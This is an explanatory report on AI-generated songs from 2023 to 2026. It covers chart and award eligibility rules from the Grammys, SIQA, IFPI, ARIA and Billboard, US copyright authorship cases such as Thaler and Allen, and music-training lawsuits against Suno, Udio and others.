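Presenters and winners at the awards spoke of hours of prompting. No study seems to have measured how many hours or attempts creators put into a song, so the evidence for this claim is what creators and companies say about themselves.

After the singer K. Michelle accused Jones of laziness, Jones's account of the work got more attention. Stereogum reports that Jones had told King that AI was not a shortcut, because "I still put in the work", but she gave no figures. Phipps writes that artists at every level spend "hours at a time" using Suno's tools. Suno is in a position to know, but it also sells the tools, and Phipps doesn't say how many artists do this or how long one song takes them.

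The KTH study offers some indirect evidence. The median prompt was about 80 characters, roughly a short sentence, but that figure leaves out people who entered their own lyrics directly into Suno, and a short prompt can still be one of many attempts. Casini and colleagues also found groups of songs with identical prompts, which shows that some users published several attempts at the same song. They suspect that most of what people generate is repeated attempts, but they couldn't test this because they saw only published songs. Their sample covers ordinary users in 2024, who may have worked quite differently from the 2026 award nominees.

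The claim of long hours is plausible because listening to a song takes minutes, even when generating it takes seconds. Hearing thirty versions of a four-minute song all the way through takes two hours.

Suno could supply better numbers, since each generation uses credits, which the company must count. But a count of attempts wouldn't show whether a user pressed the same button thirty times and kept the version that sounded best, or rewrote a verse, hummed a new melody for the chorus and replaced the drums. Whether choosing among finished versions makes someone an author is both a legal and an artistic question.

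## AI songs on the charts and the rules written for them, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, before most people had heard of song generators, the Recording Academy had to decide how much human work a song needs to win a Grammy. Michigan Public's *And the award goes to AI ft. humans* (2023) reported in June that AI alone couldn't win, but a song containing AI material could if a person had contributed to it meaningfully. The lawyer Cynthia Martens noted that this was consistent with US Copyright Office policy, which is to register only works that a human created.

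### The Grammy rule

The current version, in the Recording Academy's *69th GRAMMY Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026), applies to the ceremony of February 2027. It sets three conditions for a work with AI material in it:

- The human authorship must be meaningful and "more than de minimis", so a contribution too minor to matter doesn't count.
- The human authorship must be relevant to the category. A songwriting entry needs it in the music or the lyrics, and a performance entry needs it in the performance.
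- Nobody can win for the parts that AI generated.

The relevance condition matters most for AI songs, because it lets the Academy judge a track's writing and performance separately. The Academy treats samples in a similar way. Someone who builds a new song on an old record can win for songwriting, but the writers of the sampled song can't share the award.

In September 2023, an anonymous songwriter called Ghostwriter sought a Grammy for "Heart on My Sleeve", which used AI imitations of the voices of Drake and the Weeknd. Harvey Mason Jr., chief executive of the Recording Academy, first said the song could compete because a human had written it. Within days he ruled it out because the singers and their labels had not agreed to the use of the voices and the song was not commercially available.

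The Beatles' "Now and Then" won a Grammy in 2025. Paul McCartney had told the BBC that AI extracted John Lennon's voice from an old demo cassette. The software recovered a performance Lennon had sung rather than generating a new one.

The Recording Academy awards Grammys to named people for particular jobs, so it can largely ignore what a model did elsewhere on the track. Chart compilers have to either list the whole recording or leave it off.

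### From a novelty hit to the radio, 2024 and 2025

"Verknallt in einen Talahon" ("In Love with a Talahon") was the first fully AI-generated track to enter a national chart, according to Guinness World Records' *First fully AI-generated track to enter a national music chart*. "Talahon" is German slang for a macho young man, usually from an immigrant family, and the song was controversial. Josua Waghubinger, an Austrian producer who records as Butterbro, made it as a parody. It went viral on TikTok and entered the German singles chart at No. 48 on 15 August 2024. Waghubinger used Udio for the music, vocals and artwork. Guinness doesn't mention the lyrics, so "fully AI-generated" may describe the recording more than the song.

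The Velvet Sundown looked like an ordinary rock band when its albums appeared on Spotify in June 2025. It gained more than a million monthly listeners within weeks, although the streaming service Deezer had marked its music as AI-generated. In July, whoever ran it changed its Spotify profile to describe it as a synthetic music project under human creative direction. Much of the anger was about the late disclosure, which an AI label at release could have prevented.

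Xania Monet first charted that September. One More Shot AI's *AI Artists Just Crashed the Billboard Charts* reports that "Let Go, Let Go" climbed to No. 3 on Hot Gospel Songs and that "How Was I Supposed To Know?" appeared on Hot R&B Songs. Both charts combine streaming, sales and radio play. In late October, "How Was I Supposed To Know?" also entered Adult R&B Airplay, where Wieduwilt puts it at No. 30. That is a modest position, but the chart counts radio plays, so some radio programmers had chosen to air the song.

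By then Monet had signed with Hallwood Media, led by former Interscope executive Neil Jacobson. One More Shot AI calls the deal multimillion-dollar but gives no exact figure, so the reported $3 million may be the highest bid rather than the contract's value.

Lawrence writes that the bidding war over Monet drew public criticism from Kehlani and other R&B artists. Kehlani complained that the person behind Monet was doing none of the work. The complaint isn't accurate if Telisha Jones wrote the lyrics, as she says, but it is close to the truth about the singing, which Suno generated.

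On stage at the AI Music Awards, Romel Murphy said iHeartRadio had pulled Monet from its stations because she is AI, and accused the company of gatekeeping what fans could hear. The claim is plausible, since iHeart had promised in November 2025 not to play songs whose synthetic singers pretend to be human. Jones was openly Monet's creator by then, so it is debatable whether Monet was pretending. Murphy had promoted Monet to radio and was speaking to a sympathetic audience, so the claim needs confirmation from iHeart.

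### How few sales a number one needs

Late in 2025 "Walk My Walk", by the AI artist Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. The chart counts only paid downloads, which most listeners gave up for streaming years ago, so headlines about an AI song at number one in country music made this sound bigger than it was. Wieduwilt puts the song's sales at roughly 3,000, and about a thousand are enough to appear on the chart, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026).

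Wieduwilt describes the sales as a $3,000 investment that produced millions of dollars' worth of publicity. That wording suggests someone bought the downloads to get the chart position, but there is no evidence of that here. Still, at about a dollar a download, someone could do it for about $3,000.

Solomon Ray, the project of Christopher "Topher" Townsend, topped the equivalent gospel chart the same year. Lawrence doesn't give a sales figure, but gospel downloads are also a small market. These number ones are weak evidence that AI songs are popular. Monet's places on the combined charts and the radio chart are better evidence, because a few thousand buyers couldn't easily have produced them. Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026) reports that by August 2026 an AI song, "Rubberz", had reached the Hot 100, Billboard's main singles chart.

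A place on a small chart can still matter. Saving Country Music's *Billboard Must Address AI on the Charts NOW* criticizes Suno for advertising the chance to make a song that might chart. Billboard had asked whether AI artists were taking places from people, and the site answers that they plainly were. This is true in the narrow sense that a chart has a fixed number of places, so each AI song pushes another song down. But the displaced musician may not have lost many listeners or much income.

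### SIQA's charts and classes

SIQA responded in January 2026 by ranking AI songs separately. Its two weekly lists each have 100 places and draw on streaming, video, social media and airplay. But creators have to submit their songs, so the lists may miss popular AI songs that nobody submitted.

Wieduwilt gives three conditions for entry. Creators must disclose which generative tools they used, credit both the human and the machine contributions, and avoid cloned voices of real public figures, living or dead. The ban on cloned voices presumably applies only to cloning someone else, since SIQA has a class for singers who use a model of their own voice. Read literally, though, it would stop a famous singer from doing that too.

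SIQA's classes, which The AI Musicpreneur's *SIQA classification framework* reproduces word for word, work as follows:

- **AI-assisted:** a person fills at least one core creative role and AI fills others. The examples include human songwriting with AI production and vocals, and AI songwriting with human performance.
- **Human + AI hybrid:** an AI model of the artist's own voice sings. Everything else may be human or generated.
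- **Fully AI-generated:** AI produced the melody, lyrics, production and arrangement, while the person prompted, directed and selected.

These classes don't rank songs by how much of the work is human. Someone who clones their own voice and leaves everything else to the generator has made a hybrid. A songwriter who plays every instrument but uses a generated singer has made an AI-assisted song, despite contributing much more.

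AI-assisted is also a very broad class. The AI Musicpreneur, which applies the framework to its own index of artists, treats songwriting as decisive. If a creator starts from original diary entries or poems, the site counts the song as AI-assisted even when ChatGPT arranged the lines and Suno supplied the music and vocals. This is the site's own interpretation of the framework, but it fits SIQA's examples.

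The register relies on what artists declare to SIQA, so it helps with songs whose creators are open about their methods but can't expose a creator who never registered.

### The record industry's definition

The official charts began to exclude AI songs. In January 2026 "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you are not mine"), by an artist called Jacub, reached No. 1 on Spotify's Swedish Top 50. Music Business Worldwide's *AI-created track blocked from Sweden's Official Charts* reports that it also reached No. 14 on Spotify in Norway. But IFPI Sweden, the local branch of the recording industry's international trade body, excluded the song from the official Swedish chart, which it compiles, under a rule against songs that are mainly AI-generated.

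TechRepublic's *Bandcamp and Sweden Hit Back Against AI-Generated Music* reports that the journalist Emanuel Karlsten traced the song to executives connected with Stellar Music, a Danish publishing and marketing firm. The producers, calling themselves Team Jacub, insisted they hadn't just "pressed a button" and described AI as a tool in a process that people guided. Their defence doesn't necessarily contradict IFPI Sweden's ruling, because people can direct a song closely while a model generates most of what listeners hear, and the word "mainly" leaves unclear which of those should count.

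On 10 July 2026, IFPI announced a more precise industry labelling standard with other trade bodies, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the Grammys. According to the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA, 2026), a recording is "AI-Generated" if generative AI produced all or the primary part of its creative elements. A generated lead vocal or a generated performance on a key instrument is enough. A recording is "AI-Assisted" if people substantially created it and performed the lead vocal and main instruments, while AI supplied some other expressive elements.

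The standard covers sound recordings and leaves out lyrics and composition for now. The Academy can therefore support it without contradicting its own awards rules. An AI-generated recording can still have a prizewinning lyric written by a person.

On 29 July the three major record companies, with Believe, BMG, Concord and several other independents, proposed common rules for charts. IFPI began applying them the next day (IFPI, 2026). A recording made with generative AI qualifies only if people substantially made it, the AI service was "properly authorised and lawful", and there is no sign of chart manipulation. It must also comply with the law and the AI service's terms, and carry a suitable label for listeners.

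IFPI applied these principles to the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. It was working to extend them to 24 more national charts, including those of Germany, France, Sweden and South Korea, but not those of the United States or the United Kingdom.

The rules have two aims. IFPI's chief executive, Victoria Oakley, says that charts celebrate human artistry and that they shouldn't include songs from systems that rip off artists. The test of who made the recording serves the first aim and the licensing test serves the second, so a song could easily pass one test and fail the other.

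The licensing test is harder to apply. Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026) points out that artists would have to list every AI tool they used, and that only a small minority of tools have full licences from the music industry. ArtistDirect notes that Warner had settled its lawsuits with both Suno and Udio, while Universal had settled with Udio, so a generator could have one label's permission but lack another's.

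The record companies also have an interest in the test, because they sell the licences it requires. Complete Music Update adds that trade groups own or have ties to many chart compilers, and that others rely on record companies as clients. This gives creators of AI songs reason to doubt that the charts are neutral about their work, though it doesn't make the rules wrong. SIQA has a similar conflict of interest on the other side.

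### Australia's rule in practice

ARIA adopted a version of the principles after a dispute over Queensland DJ and producer Josh Fawaz's cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer". The track peaked at No. 2 on ARIA's Top 20 Australian singles chart in May 2026 and had spent 16 weeks on the chart by late August. PBS's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* reports that it was still at No. 4 on the day ARIA announced its rule. By then, Fawaz had updated the credits to disclose AI vocals and drums.

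ARIA found the cover of "Like a Prayer" ineligible, based on information from Fawaz, because the definition concerns who performs on the recording. People wrote the song in the 1980s, so machine composition could not have been the reason.

ARIA (2026) applied the rule starting with the chart dated 31 August. Its published answers to questions permit generated backing vocals under a human lead, AI mastering, AI drum machines and short AI samples in the background. A track with a generated lead vocal is ineligible even if humans mix and edit it. An artist can replace the generated parts with human performances and submit the result as a new recording, but it doesn't inherit the old version's chart history.

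ARIA's enforcement depends on declarations. It asks about generative AI whenever someone submits a release, and goes back to the rights holder if someone raises a credible concern. The artist can supply evidence and appeal to a committee, then to ARIA's board. If ARIA rules against the track, it can correct old charts and take back awards for number ones. Information Age's *ARIA bans AI-generated music from Australian charts* quotes a warning that detection keeps getting harder and that a threshold for AI input may be difficult to prove.

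ARIA's reasons for the rule are less consistent than its definitions. In its code of practice, ARIA (2026) says the charts are meant to report accurately on music consumption in Australia. If so, leaving out a song that Australians are playing makes the chart less accurate. In its answers to questions, ARIA gives the charts the narrower purpose of recording the consumption of human music and celebrating its success. The rule makes sense for that purpose, but a reader who wants to know what Australians listened to will need other figures as well.

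Another reason, according to ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, was that a chart rewarding unlicensed AI output would undercut the recorded music ARIA represents. Yet ARIA left a licensing test out of its chart rules because, it said, licensing was still developing. A song with a generated lead vocal is ineligible even if every rights holder licensed the generator, but a song with a human lead singer can chart with backing vocals from an unlicensed generator. The rule protects human performers much more directly than it protects the owners of training data.

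Recordings that are ineligible for the ARIA charts are also ineligible for the ARIA Awards. The ARIA (2026) awards criteria already barred entries in which AI is the "sole or central element". Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia's official charts* reports that any AI tool used must also be properly authorised, although the AI section in a version of the criteria on ARIA's website doesn't include this requirement.

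### Labels without exclusion

On 25 August, the day of ARIA's announcement, Billboard committed to identifying the AI songs on its charts and in its articles while continuing to count them. Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework* notes that Billboard did not adopt an eligibility rule. This approach suits a chart meant to report what people play and buy, provided the labels are accurate.

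Luminate, which supplies Billboard's chart data, announced its own AI labels the same day. Its software flags songs that are likely to be AI-made, and then an audio-matching tool checks them. Luminate (2026) had identified thousands of AI items but wasn't yet showing the labels to customers. It also warned that a missing label doesn't prove a song is human-made, because it hadn't checked its whole database.

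Luminate says "AI Generated" means a fully AI-created track, and its announcement pictured "How Was I Supposed To Know?" as an example. Jones says she wrote every word of that song. The label is reasonable for the recording, but Luminate says it also applies to songs, and it seems wrong for this one. A lyricist in Jones's position might use the review process Luminate promised for incorrect tags.

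The main streaming services have taken different approaches:

- Deezer has detected and tagged AI music since 2025, and Billboard has used its tool to check songs on the charts.
- Apple Music said on 20 August 2026 that it would label songs that creators had materially generated with AI.
- Spotify said on 11 August that it would put an "AI Personas" badge on artist profiles with AI-generated identities from mid-September. By default it would also keep their music out of its editorial and algorithmic recommendations.

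Spotify's badge depends on the performer's identity, while Deezer and Apple look at the music. If Jones released the same recordings under her own name and photograph, Spotify's policy as announced might not apply. Losing recommendations could matter more to an AI artist than a chart ban, because many listeners find new songs through them. Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, went further in January 2026 and banned music generated wholly or in substantial part by AI.

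### One song under three rule books

If someone writes original lyrics and a generator supplies the melody, voice and backing, SIQA would class the song as AI-assisted because a person filled a core creative role. ARIA would class the recording as AI-generated, because an AI-generated lead vocal is enough for that label, and would keep it off the charts.

Under the Grammy rules, the song's eligibility would depend on the category. Songwriting categories such as Best R&B Song require human authorship in the music or the lyrics, so the lyrics could make it eligible. The lyricist could be nominated, but nobody could win for the generated melody. The song would almost certainly be ineligible for Best R&B Solo Performance because no person sang or played on it. Its creator might argue that choosing among thirty takes shapes a performance, but the Academy has sole discretion to reject that argument.

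Album awards are harder to predict. Starting with the 2027 awards, songwriters share the prize in most genre album categories, so a lyricist could argue that songwriting is relevant to those categories too. It isn't clear, though, that lyrics alone would make an album of AI-generated performances eligible.

The table shows how the three sets of rules apply to this song and four others. The Grammy columns are inferences from the wording of the rules, since the Academy decides each case itself.

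| How people made the song | SIQA class | ARIA charts | Grammy for songwriting | Grammy for performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lyrics; generated melody, voice and backing | AI-assisted | Ineligible | Possible for the lyricist | Ineligible |
| Generated words and melody; human singer and band | AI-assisted | Apparently eligible | Ineligible | Possible |
| Human words and melody; model of the singer's own voice working from text; generated backing | Human + AI hybrid | Ineligible | Possible | Probably ineligible |
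| Human words and melody; voice model following the singer's own sung guide; human band | Human + AI hybrid | Possibly eligible | Possible | Possible |
| One-line prompt, first result | Fully AI-generated | Ineligible | Ineligible | Ineligible |

Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), by a guest writer, criticises the new labels and chart rules for identifying generated recordings but ignoring AI-assisted writing, as in the song with generated words and a human band. PBS quotes a version of ARIA's rule that also requires humans to have written the song. If ARIA does require this, the labelling definitions it adopted don't help it to check, because they leave out lyrics and composition. The audio may contain traces of a generated vocal, but it won't show that a human singer's lyrics came from a chatbot.

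The two hybrid songs differ in whether the singer actually sang. ARIA accepts some tools that materially change a human performance, such as one that translates a sung vocal into another language. A voice model that follows a sung guide might qualify for the same reason, but one that works from typed lyrics would count as a generated lead vocal. The finished tracks could sound the same, so a singer hoping to chart in Australia should probably keep the guide recording as evidence.

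## Who counts as the author of an AI song, 2023 to 2026

Chart compilers and prize committees can choose their own tests of human involvement, but US copyright law requires a human author for everything it protects. This requirement determines what a creator such as Telisha Jones can stop others from copying, and therefore what she can sell to a record company.

Copyright exists from the moment someone writes down or records a work, but US owners generally have to register the work before they can sue. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, released in January 2025, is the fullest official account of how copyright law applies to works made with AI. No US court seems to have ruled on who is the author of a generated song, so creators have to rely on that report and on two court cases about pictures.

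### Why the author has to be human

In the early 1880s the photographer Napoleon Sarony took a portrait of Oscar Wilde, and the Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company sold copies without permission. The company argued that the picture had no author because a camera had made it. In 1884 the Supreme Court disagreed. It defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin" and noted that Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, set the light and shade, and drawn out the expression.

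*Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* established that using a machine doesn't rule out authorship. But Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, explained in a 2008 appeals ruling that photographers have copyright only to the extent that a picture reflects their own decisions about things like pose, background and lighting.

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested whether a work needs a human author. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, he applied in 2019 to register a picture, naming an AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author and himself as its owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a district court upheld the refusal in 2023.

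The federal appeals court in Washington agreed in 2025, relying on provisions of the Copyright Act that make sense only if authors are people. Under those provisions, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, an author's widow or children can exercise certain rights after the author's death, and applicants must give the author's nationality or home country.

Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, reports that on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court refused, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal. The refusal ended the case, but it was not a ruling that the lower court was right.

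The case also settles little for most creators of AI songs. Thaler had said he played no part in making the picture. His question to the Supreme Court, which the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter* reproduces, was about works without a "direct, traditional authorial contribution" from a person. Someone who writes lyrics has made that kind of contribution.

### Why prompts are not enough

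Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself, so anyone may write a song about a breakup as long as they don't copy another writer's words or tune. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology of early 2025, prompts are instructions that convey ideas, and that the AI system determines how to express them.

It based this partly on older disputes between people. In one, a man assembled a set of maps and gave a printer exact directions for combining them. He was the author, because the printer's work was mechanical. But a client who gives a sculptor detailed suggestions is not an author of the sculpture, because the sculptor decides what it looks like.

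The Office thinks a generator is much more like the sculptor. The same prompt can produce a different result each time, and Udio told users in its guide that one text describes an infinite number of possible tracks. Universal Music compared the user to a person who asks a friend for "a pretty love song in a major key" and later claims to be a co-writer. Universal has an obvious interest in limiting rights in AI songs, but Boomy, an AI music company, and the publisher Peer Music also said in a joint comment that they found it hard to imagine how a single prompt could support a claim to a complex output.

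To show how much a prompt leaves to the software, the Copyright Office asked an image generator for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The software determined the cat's breed and pose, and added a human hand holding the paper. A request for slow R&B with a soulful female voice likewise leaves the melody, the chords and the phrasing of each line to the generator.

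In the Copyright Office's view, revising the prompt doesn't strengthen a user's claim to copyright, because the user is only "re-rolling" the dice. The Supreme Court held in a 1991 case about a telephone directory that copyright requires originality and that hard work alone isn't enough. So the hours of prompting that winners described at the AI Music Awards don't count towards copyright.

The Office left open the possibility that prompts could be enough to make the user an author if a future system gives users so much control that its own part becomes mechanical. A user's claim is weaker when the system rewrites prompts before using them, as Udio did in 2024 when it replaced artists' names with general descriptions.

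### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen won an art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. He applied to register the whole picture without mentioning AI, but the Copyright Office learned he had used it after the national press covered his win.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Allen said he entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four images each time, which gave him about 2,500 to choose from. He asked for variations on one he liked, picked a version, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. He wouldn't reveal the prompts, saying that would be like explaining a magic trick.

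The Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own changes if he disclaimed what Midjourney had generated. He declined and sued in September 2024. He asked for judgment without a trial in August 2025, and the law professor Edward Lee filed a brief in support, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. The Office filed its reply and its own request for judgment on 16 January 2026. As of June, Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* listed no later coverage.

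A decision may be narrower than creators of AI songs would like. The judge is reviewing an agency's refusal and will defer to its findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The Office argues that even if Allen wins, the court can only tell it to reconsider the application.

Allen's best argument is that he worked like a photographer. A wildlife photographer can leave a camera in a forest without knowing when an animal will walk past, and keep one frame in a thousand. Jackson Pollock couldn't predict where each drop of paint would land. A record producer might listen to thirty takes of a vocal and keep one. If chance and machinery don't stop these people from being authors, it is hard to see why they should stop someone who refines a prompt hundreds of times and rejects nearly every result. Law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that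 a person should count as the author if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception.

The U.S. Copyright Office agrees that randomness does not rule out copyright, but it focuses on control over expression. Pollock chose the colours and the number of layers, and applied the paint with his own movements. The wildlife photographer chose the location, angle and exposure. Photographers own only what such choices produce. In one case the Office cites, a photographer had no claim to the pose of a father carrying his daughter, their clothes or the church behind them.

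Allen, by contrast, described the subject, tone, style and composition in general terms, and Midjourney determined nearly everything visible in the image. The Office also found no sign that his first 623 prompts influenced how the software handled the last one. Law professor Daniel Gervais compares this kind of selection to walking into a gallery hoping to find a painting of an elephant at sunset and finding one that fits.

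The comparison with a producer is also weak because a producer picks from takes that a singer has performed, so the recording has a human author even if picking a take counts for little. If a generator made the takes, the person who picks one is the only possible author of the recording.

The Office's reply is convincing for short prompts, but the Office doesn't specify how much control is enough. Copyright usually covers an ordinary snapshot from an automatic phone camera, even if the photographer did little more than point the phone. Pointing the phone still determines what is in the picture, while the prompt "slow tempo R&B" determines very little of a melody.

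Newer tools make the question harder. The Office notes in its brief that Allen's case doesn't concern models from 2025 that let users edit an image step by step in plain English. Suno's v6 lets users edit songs in a similar way. Someone who shaped a song through fifty such edits would have a better argument than Allen, provided the edits settled details of the music rather than only asking for a different mood.

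### A different answer in Beijing

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court decided that a man who had made a picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion was its author. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the court also accepted that an author must be human, but found that his choice of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments reflected his personal expression. The Office itself refused to register Allen's image, although he had used four times as many prompts.

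The two decisions differ mainly on whether choosing and refining prompts counts as expression or only as a request. The Chinese ruling concerned a picture and doesn't bind other courts, so a court might treat a song differently. Still, a creator could have rights in a track in one country but not in another, which is awkward for music that streaming services sell worldwide.

India's copyright office takes a different position, Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*. The office rejected an application naming the AI system DABUS as author after DABUS's creator refused to amend it.

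These decisions don't judge whether the result is art. The US Copyright Office doesn't assess artistic merit, and it never claimed that Allen's picture lacked originality. A prizewinning image can have no copyright owner even though a dull holiday photograph has one. The jury of creators at the AI Music Awards could likewise honour a recording that nobody owns, and owning a recording wouldn't show that it was good.

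### Human work that survives in the output

Creators have a stronger claim to authorship when they put their own work into a generator and people can still recognise it in the result. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses and had an AI system make it look photorealistic. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the picture, *Rose Enigma*, but only for what remained of the drawing, such as the outline of the mask and the placement of the leaves. The registration didn't cover the realistic lighting and shading. The Office refused another applicant, who had asked software to redo a photograph in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, because the result didn't clearly show the original photograph.

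A hummed tune should be treated like Kashtanova's drawing. If someone uploads an original melody and Suno's Covers feature keeps it, that person is the author of the melody, but not of the chords and backing that Suno adds. Someone who writes the notes in Suno Studio using MIDI has even better evidence of authorship.

People can also hold copyright in a creative selection and arrangement of generated material. Kashtanova made a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, with images from Midjourney. The US Copyright Office registered the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual images. The nearest equivalent in music is a producer who generates dozens of stems, keeps some and decides where each one enters. Tools that regenerate a chosen passage might also give users enough control to qualify as authors, depending on how they use them.

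Pairing human lyrics with one generated tune wouldn't qualify as an arrangement, because the Office generally won't register a compilation of only two or three elements. It cites a congressional report that gives a composition of words and music as an example of too few elements.

For vocals, the most useful precedent is "Where That Came From", a 2024 song by the country singer Randy Travis, whose speech has been limited since a stroke. James Dupré recorded the vocal, and an AI model built from Travis's old recordings converted it into Travis's voice while keeping Dupré's phrasing and dynamics. The US Copyright Office registered the sound recording because the team had used AI as a tool rather than to generate the expression.

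Ava Bently's creator lost her singing voice too, but her position looks weaker. Unless someone supplies a sung guide for the generated voice, no person decides the phrasing, and the Office would probably treat the vocal as generated. The Office says it strongly supports creators with disabilities, but it applies the same distinction to them as to everyone else, which favours people who can find another singer to record the guide. Entries in SIQA's Human + AI hybrid class can fall on either side of that distinction, since a voice model can follow a real performance or work from typed words.

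### Who owns a song with human lyrics

Jones's public accounts suggest that she wrote every word of "How Was I Supposed To Know?" and that Suno supplied the melody, the backing and the voice. If so, she owns the lyrics, which can be heard in the song, but nobody appears to own the tune or the sound recording in the United States.

The table applies the Office's reasoning to this and other ways of working. The entries are inferences, because the Office judges each song on its facts.

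| Part of the song | Likely owner in the US | What other people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics that a person wrote | The lyricist | Use them only with a licence |
| Generated melody and chords | Nobody | Set new words to them |
| Melody that a person hummed or wrote, still recognisable | That person | Use it only with a licence, but copy the generated chords |
| Generated vocal and backing | Nobody | Sample any passage without protected words or melody |
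| Creative arrangement of many generated stems | Possibly the arranger | Take a single stem, but not the whole arrangement |
| Human vocal that AI converted to another voice | The performer or label | Sample it only with a licence |

To register her song, Jones would claim the lyrics and disclaim the generated music and vocals. The U.S. Copyright Office asks only for a brief statement, but leaving it out is risky because courts can invalidate a registration if the applicant knowingly claimed someone else's material. By January 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works made with AI, up from hundreds a year earlier. Those registrations cover what people contributed, so the increase doesn't mean generated material has become easier to own.

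A song generator's terms of service can't give the user copyright in a melody that has no human author. The terms are a contract between the company and the user, in which the company can transfer any rights it has, promise not to sue, or let only paying subscribers sell their songs. But the company has no copyright in such a melody to transfer, and a clause saying that the user "owns" the song doesn't bind a stranger who copies it. In *Why AI Song Generators Don't Grant Copyright* (2026), a guest writer for Hypebot blames the design of the products for this "authorship gap".

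Anyone who wants to record a cover of Jones's song still needs a licence, because her words are part of the composition. An instrumental version might not need one. Josh Fawaz's AI song is itself a cover of "Like a Prayer", whose writers keep their rights in the composition however he makes the recording. Fawaz gains no copyright in the AI vocals, though he may own the parts he produced himself.

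Sampling is riskier than it looks from the table, because nobody can tell by listening whether a person or a generator wrote the bass line. A producer who takes eight bars from an AI song, assuming they are free to use, could be copying a melody the song's creator hummed. The producer can use the disclaimers to check what the creator claimed.

Songwriting royalties also depend on authorship. In the United States, streaming services can use songs under a blanket licence and pay through the Mechanical Licensing Collective. The U.S. Copyright Office has told the collective that musical works without human authorship don't qualify. Jones's song should qualify because of her lyrics, but a song made from a one-line prompt should earn nothing under the licence.

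Record companies face the largest change, because a conventional contract gives the label the copyright in the artist's recordings. If Suno generated Xania Monet's vocals and backing, Hallwood Media may have no such copyright to acquire. It can still pay for Jones's lyrics, for her promise to work with no other label and for the use of Monet's name, which trademark law may protect. It can also share in streaming income, since services can pay for a recording under a contract even if nobody owns it. But Hallwood probably couldn't sue someone who reused one of Monet's backing tracks. Jones should be careful about signing the usual promise that the artist owns the recordings she delivers.

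## Lawsuits over the music used for training, 2024 to 2026

Telisha Jones can own the lyrics of "How Was I Supposed To Know?" even if Suno broke the law by training on other people's recordings. The training lawsuits are about what developers copied before she used Suno, and the main ones are against the companies that built the models, not their users.

In their report on the AI Music Awards, Richwine and Ross named Anthropic and OpenAI as companies facing such suits. Both make chatbots, and the music claims against them are mostly about lyrics. The suits against song generators matter much more for the awards because Jones makes Xania Monet's recordings with Suno. The table shows the main cases as of late 2026.

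| Defendant | Who is suing | Where | Music at issue | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno | Universal and Sony; Warner has settled | Massachusetts | Sound recordings | Fair use motions due in June 2027 |
| Udio | Sony; Universal and Warner have settled | New York | Sound recordings | Continuing |
| Suno | GEMA | Munich | Compositions | GEMA won |
| Anthropic | Universal, Concord and ABKCO | California | Lyrics | Judge heard arguments in October 2026 |
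| OpenAI | GEMA | Munich | Lyrics | GEMA won |

GEMA collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany. Music labels in India, including T-Series and Saregama, also asked in February 2025 to join a news agency's suit against OpenAI in Delhi.

### Fair use and market dilution

In the United States the AI companies' main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. Klehr Harrison's *In a first of its kind ruling a Delaware federal court rejects*, a law firm's commentary, lists the four factors a judge weighs:

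- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copied work
- how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was
- the effect on the work's value or potential market

The second factor helps the music companies, because copyright protects creative works like songs more strongly than factual ones. Developers copy whole recordings, which would normally count against them under the third factor, but judges have excused this when the purpose required it. The two sides therefore argue mostly about purpose and market harm.

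Both sides can cite Supreme Court decisions about whether a use of copyrighted work has a new purpose. In 1994 the Court held that 2 Live Crew's rude version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use, because a parody can transform a song by commenting on it. In 2023 it ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed Warhol's portrait of Prince to a magazine. The portrait looked quite different from the photograph it was based on, but magazines could use either one to illustrate a story about Prince. A developer can argue that finding statistical patterns in recordings is a new purpose, while a label can reply that people listen to generated songs for the same reasons they listen to the originals.

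The simplest market harm occurs when a generator reproduces an existing song, so people don't need to pay for the original. Copyright owners may also lose the fees that developers would have paid for a training licence. Under a broader theory, called market dilution, training harms owners by flooding the market with competing works, even when none of them copies a particular song.

The fourth factor is worded broadly enough to include dilution, but copyright doesn't normally protect anyone from competition. A band that learned to play from Motown records can win over Motown's listeners without owing the label anything if it copies none of the songs.

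Causation is also a problem for the labels, because a generator trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright music could flood streaming services too. A label would have to show that copying its recordings made the generated songs more numerous or more competitive.

### What judges have decided about training

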